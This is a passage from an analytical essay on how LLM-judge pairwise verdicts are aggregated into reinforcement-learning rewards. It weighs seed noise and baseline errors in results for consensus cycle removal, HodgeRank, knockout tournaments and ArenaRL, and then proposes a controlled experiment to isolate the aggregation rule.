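| Cycles broken by removing random verdicts | 51.6 |
| Cycles broken by reversing random verdicts | 51.0 |
| Rank Centrality | 49.9 |
| Plackett–Luce | 51.5 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 |
| Topological consensus | 52.9 |

The spread of scores across seeds was about 0.8 to 1.5 points. If these figures are standard deviations, the 1.3-point difference between consensus and win rate has a standard error of about 0.7. The 95% confidence interval is then roughly −0.3 to 2.9, which is consistent with either no effect or a substantial one.

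### HodgeRank as a check on the noise

HodgeRank provides a useful check because its scores are Borda scores on a different scale when the judge compares every pair. With W wins, L losses and T ties among n responses, a response's HodgeRank score in this experiment is (W − L)/n. If a tie counts as half a win, its win rate is

(W + T/2)/(n − 1) = ½ + (W − L)/(2(n − 1)).

GRPO's normalisation removes the difference in scale between the HodgeRank and win-rate rewards, so both should train the same policy. The 0.9-point gap between them would then be noise, and it is more than two thirds as large as the gap between consensus and win rate.

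However, the paper's appendix doesn't say how ties count toward the win rate. If a tie counts as zero wins, the two rewards differ. In a group of four, a response with one win and two losses would have a higher win rate than a response with three ties, but a lower HodgeRank score. This could affect many groups. When Liu and colleagues measured cycles on a benchmark, about 8% of comparisons were ties. If ties occur independently at that rate, 39% of groups of four contain at least one.

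Comparing consensus with HodgeRank avoids the problem because both count a tie as zero. Their rewards differ only in groups that contain a cycle. Consensus scored 0.4 points higher, again with a standard error of about 0.7, so this comparison provides almost no evidence that removing cycles helps.

The random-removal and reversal rules also match HodgeRank in groups without a cycle. The averages for these four rules span 1.9 points. If the standard deviation between seeds is about 1.1, noise alone would produce a range this large 5–10% of the time. This is weak evidence that how a rule breaks cycles matters, and the order is plausible, with the consensus method first and random reversal last.

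Random reversal isn't a fair test of reversing wrong verdicts, though, because the algorithm finds a cycle and reverses one of the verdicts in it at random. A better test would reverse only the verdicts that contradict the consensus order, so that each response is rewarded according to its place in that order.

### Two baselines with errors in their descriptions

The low score for Rank Centrality may result from a mistake. The method should move from each response to those that beat it, so that it spends most of its time on good responses, but the algorithm printed in the appendix moves from winners to losers. In the four-candidate example, the printed algorithm would give D a reward of 0.40 and A, B and C 0.20 each. A policy trained to lose comparisons would probably score well below the starting model, but the Rank Centrality policy scored 49.9, compared with 49.0 for the starting model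 in the earlier version of the paper. The code may therefore differ from the printed algorithm.

Plackett–Luce, as described, estimates a strength for each response and uses its logarithm as the reward. A response without any wins gets a strength of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. Every group without ties or cycles contains such a response, so the code must replace this reward with a finite value. That value affects all the advantages, because one extreme reward makes the other responses' advantages nearly equal after normalisation.

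The earlier version also tested Elo ratings. The program updates them in repeated passes through the verdicts, stopping after 100 passes or once a pass changes no rating by 0.01 points or more. In an even cycle, each match keeps moving the ratings by about 16 points, so the program always runs all 100 passes and the final ratings depend on the order of the matches.

### How many groups could consensus rewards change?

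Removing cycles can affect training only in groups that have them. With the prompts Liu and colleagues tried, Qwen3-32B produced cycles for 2.3% to 6.7% of benchmark prompts with four responses each. The rewards change little even in those groups. In the four-candidate example, consensus rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −3 correlate at 0.93 with the unmodified rewards of 1, 1, 1 and −3. In the example with one wrong verdict, the correlation is 0.95.

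In the earlier version, training reportedly raised the Arena-Hard score from 49.0 to 51.4 with win rates and to 52.7 with consensus rewards. Consensus rewards would therefore have increased the gain by about half, which is large given that they changed the rewards only slightly and in a minority of groups.

Cycles may be far more common in training than on the benchmark, because training groups can be larger and their responses more alike. Hu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, sampled ten Llama-3-70B responses per problem and had GPT-4o compare them. Cycles appeared in 64% of the response sets for programming problems and 38% of those for mathematics problems. If cycles were that common in training, a substantial effect from changing the aggregation rule would be easier to explain. A developer could check how common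 they are by recording the share of training groups that contain a cycle, which requires no extra judge calls if the judge already compares every pair.

### Other prompts, judges and group sizes

If consensus rewards help by removing cycles, their advantage should be larger when the judge produces more cycles. The earlier version tested this with four judge prompts. Each score is the highest from any checkpoint in two training runs. Accuracy is how often the judge preferred the good response to a bad one on the benchmark.

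| Judge's prompt | Prompts with a cycle | Accuracy | Win rate | Elo | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, weighted criteria | 6.7% | 85.7% | 51.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 |
| Short | 6.3% | 84.2% | 51.2 | 50.8 | 52.7 |
| Ranked criteria, prefer a winner | 5.7% | 82.0% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.1 |
| Ranked criteria, tie if in doubt | 2.3% | 76.8% | 51.4 | 51.8 | 52.0 |

Consensus rewards ranked first with every prompt, which is some evidence of a real advantage. But their advantage over win rate barely varied with the cycle rate, since it was 0.6 points for both the prompt with the most cycles and the one with the fewest. The results also don't clearly support tie handling as the cause, because the prompt that encourages ties should then have shown a large advantage, and it didn't.

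Liu and colleagues argue that their method is robust because its scores are almost uncorrelated with the cycle rate, whereas the correlation is −0.38 for win rate and −0.60 for Elo. Four prompts are too few to support this, because a correlation of 0.60 or stronger in either direction would occur about 40% of the time even if there were no relationship.

The later version repeats the prompt test. Consensus rewards with the detailed prompt scored 51.8 there but 52.9 in the paper's main results, so scores can vary by 1.1 points with the same method and prompt, which is nearly as large as the reported advantage over win rate. The earlier version lists the same consensus scores for code, mathematics and writing in two experiments that supposedly used different judge prompts, but the win-rate scores differ. At least one of the prompt descriptions may be wrong, in which case one of the comparisons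 would change both the prompt and the aggregation rule.

Further tests in the earlier version also mostly favour consensus rewards. Across three judges, their advantage on Arena-Hard averaged 1.3 points and was largest (2.3 points) with the small judge Qwen3-14B. When the researchers trained a smaller policy, Qwen3-8B, with a related algorithm, the advantage was 0.5 points, and win-rate rewards did slightly better on a writing benchmark. Consensus rewards also stayed ahead for groups of four to seven responses. Cycles should be much more common in the larger groups, but Liu and colleagues report only that the advantage varied with group size, not that it grew.

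### Knockout rewards in Tournament-GRPO

*Tournament-GRPO* reports a much larger difference, 52.28 against 46.25 after one epoch of training. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, searches the web and writes eight long research reports for each prompt, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compares them. The baseline rewards each report with its win rate over all 28 pairs. The alternative runs one or more knockout tournaments, in which a report earns a point for every round it wins.

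The table gives scores on Deep Research Bench, which evaluates such reports, and on HealthBench-Professional. The judge used in training graded the two-epoch comparison, and a model not used in training regraded the first-epoch policies.

| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 1, new judge | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, all pairs | 28 | 46.25 | 50.57 | 35.50 | 51.69 |
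| 1 knockout | 7 | 42.40 | 50.20 | 38.64 | 51.30 |
| 2 knockouts | 14 | 51.01 | 52.96 | 42.02 | 52.54 |
| 3 knockouts | 21 | 52.28 | 47.81 | 38.71 | 51.56 |
| 4 knockouts | 28 | 46.33 | 55.04 | 43.06 | 51.05 |
| 8 knockouts | 56 | 46.98 | 53.84 | – | – |

The 6-point advantage comes from the best of five settings. With four knockouts, which require the same number of judge calls as the baseline, the advantage after the first epoch is 0.08 points. Across all five settings, the advantage averages 1.5 points after the first epoch and 1.4 after the second.

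Each result comes from a single training run, and the scores change erratically with the number of knockouts. Using three knockouts gives the best score after the first epoch and the worst after the second. The researchers graded the policies three times with the new judge, and the standard deviations were at most 0.10 points. But those deviations measure only noise in the grading, and training the same policy again could produce much larger differences.

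The results from the new judge are better evidence for knockouts, because all four tested settings scored 3 to 8 points above the baseline. But all four comparisons use the same baseline run, so an unusually low score on that run could explain every gain. On HealthBench, the knockout policies averaged 51.6, almost exactly the baseline's score.

### Aggregation or the form of judging?

In both methods, the judge compares two reports at a time, with the same instructions to pick one winner, so the knockout advantage, if real, must come from aggregation in a broad sense. Showing the judge more reports at once brought no clear benefit. In another version of *Tournament-GRPO*, the judge compares four reports and picks two. Averaged over the same five numbers of repeats, this version scored 46.5 after the first epoch and 51.6 after the second, slightly below the two-report version's 47.8 and 52.0.

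The two aggregation rules differ even when there are no cycles. Suppose the judge always follows the same ranking of eight reports. Win rates are then evenly spaced from 1 to 0, but a report's average points per knockout, from best to worst, are

3, 1.43, 1.00, 0.69, 0.46, 0.29, 0.14, 0.

After normalisation, the best report has an advantage of 2.32 under knockouts and 1.53 under win rates, while the worst has −0.96 and −1.53. Knockouts therefore push the policy towards the best report more strongly than win rates do, and penalise bad reports less. A developer could test the effect of this difference by spacing the reports' scores the same way under both rules.

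The order in which the judge sees two reports could also matter. The baseline makes 28 calls for 28 pairs, so it judges each pair in only one order. Repeated knockouts reshuffle the reports, so if two of them meet again, the judge may see them in the other order, which can average out some position bias. The paper does not measure how often the judge produced cycles, so it provides no direct evidence about their effect.

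### Five tournament formats with the same rewards

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid the difference in spacing by turning the result of every tournament into a ranking and giving evenly spaced rewards, from 1 for first place to 0 for last. They trained Qwen3-8B to plan trips using online tools, with eight responses per group, and had the judge compare each pair in both orders. The table shows how often evaluators preferred the trained policy's answer to a reference answer.

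| Format | Comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each response against a fixed one | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss tournament | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% |

The policy scored 16.4% before reinforcement learning, and training with any of the formats raised that score. The seeded knockout first compares each response with the policy's most predictable answer, then uses the results to keep strong responses apart in the early rounds. It used half as many comparisons as a round robin and came within 0.4 points of the round robin's score. *ArenaRL* adopted this format, as did *ArenaFlow* (2026), a later method for training agents.

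Formats with more comparisons did as well or better, as we would expect if the extra comparisons average out random errors, so the results don't isolate the effect of cycles. If each of the 250 test queries provided one independent verdict, the standard error of a single policy's score would also be about 3 points, so most of the differences in the table could be noise.

The same seeded method scored 41.8% in the paper's main experiment, 9.3 points higher than in this comparison. Zhang and colleagues may have used different settings there, such as a larger group. Scores for the tournament formats differ by 5.1 points from lowest to highest, so training settings can apparently matter more than the format.

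Converting the results to ranks also separates candidates that a cycle leaves tied. In the four-candidate example, A, B and C have equal numbers of wins after a round robin, but the ranking puts one of them first, one second and one third. Their rewards become 1, 2/3 and 1/3 in some order, although the win counts provide no reason to separate them.

### Fine-tuning on the selected response

Hu and colleagues remove cycles before choosing responses for a policy to imitate. They add up the verdicts of three small judges, order the responses with a weighted version of the greedy procedure above, and drop the verdicts that contradict the order. They then rank the responses by how many others each can reach by following the remaining arrows.

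For the training test, Qwen1.5-14B wrote eight responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The researchers used several methods to select responses and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the selected ones. The table shows the trained models' win rates, with the original model set at 50%. ContraSolver is another method that looks for contradictory preferences in a graph.

| Selection method | AlpacaEval | LIMA | Koala | Self-Instruct |
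|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random response | 47.10% | 58.52% | 60.46% | 44.55% |
| Longest response | 49.99% | 59.21% | 64.04% | 50.62% |
| ContraSolver | 51.12% | 58.97% | 63.36% | 50.84% |
| Three judges, cycles removed | 53.50% | 60.80% | 65.91% | 52.47% |

Selection matters, since a random choice did worst on all four benchmarks. But the table doesn't isolate the effect of removing cycles. ContraSolver used one large judge, Qwen2-72B, so the last two rows differ in their judges as well as their rules. The test also didn't include combining the three small judges without removing cycles. Choosing the longest response scored 1.6 to 3.5 points below the full method.

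Hu and colleagues do include that version in a test of selection without training. Across five benchmarks, removing cycles raised the average score from 54.87 to 56.98, but the comparison may exaggerate the benefit. If the version with cycles uses the same final ranking step, every member of the top cycle can reach all the other responses, so they tie for first place and the method breaks the tie by listing order. For the single judge Qwen2-72B, removing cycles raised the average from 53.07 to 55.02, but a Bradley–Terry fit already reached 53.88. An ordinary rule that leaves the cycles in place therefore produced more than a third of the gain.

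### An experiment that could isolate the rule

A conclusive experiment would keep the policy, judge, prompts and verdicts the same and change only the aggregation rule. *Joint Consistency* (2026) makes this comparison for selection by applying Copeland, Elo and Bradley–Terry to the same stored verdicts, but no one appears to have made it for training.

To test whether the aggregation rule changes the trained policy, a researcher could train on a fixed set of responses. The policy would write eight responses per prompt, and the judge would compare every pair several times in both orders. The researcher could then calculate the rewards under each rule, count the prompts where the rewards differ, and train one policy per rule on the same responses. Any difference between the policies larger than the variation between random seeds would have to come from the rule.

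A second stage would use online training, where stored verdicts are not enough because each policy soon writes responses of its own. The researcher would need to run the same judge throughout and save its verdicts, to check later what the other rules would have rewarded. Several versions of the reward would help to separate the possible causes:

- Win rate with ties as half a win, and HodgeRank. These should produce the same policy on average, so the difference between them measures noise.
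- Consensus rewards and random removal, which differ only in the verdicts they drop.
- Win rate with every advantage set to zero in groups that contain a cycle. If this policy does as well as the others, those groups contribute little to training.
- The maximal lottery, with each response rewarded by its probability in the lottery. This rule uses the strength of the judge's preferences and treats a stable cycle as real.

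The evaluation should use a different judge from the one used in training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), for example, compares policies trained with different types of judge by evaluating them with a separate gold-standard judge.

Benchmark win rates would miss some of the effects. If one rule leads the policy to write A and another leads it to write C, the two policies could get similar scores against a fixed opponent while giving users quite different answers. Researchers should therefore also compare the content, length, style and variety of each policy's responses to the same prompts. This comparison matters most for prompts where the judge's preferences remain cyclic after many queries, because the rules then reward different responses.

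Such an experiment would need more seeds than any published one has used. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, detecting a true difference of 1.3 points 80% of the time requires about 12 runs per rule. Detecting a difference of 0.4 points, the observed gap between consensus and HodgeRank, requires about 120 runs per rule.
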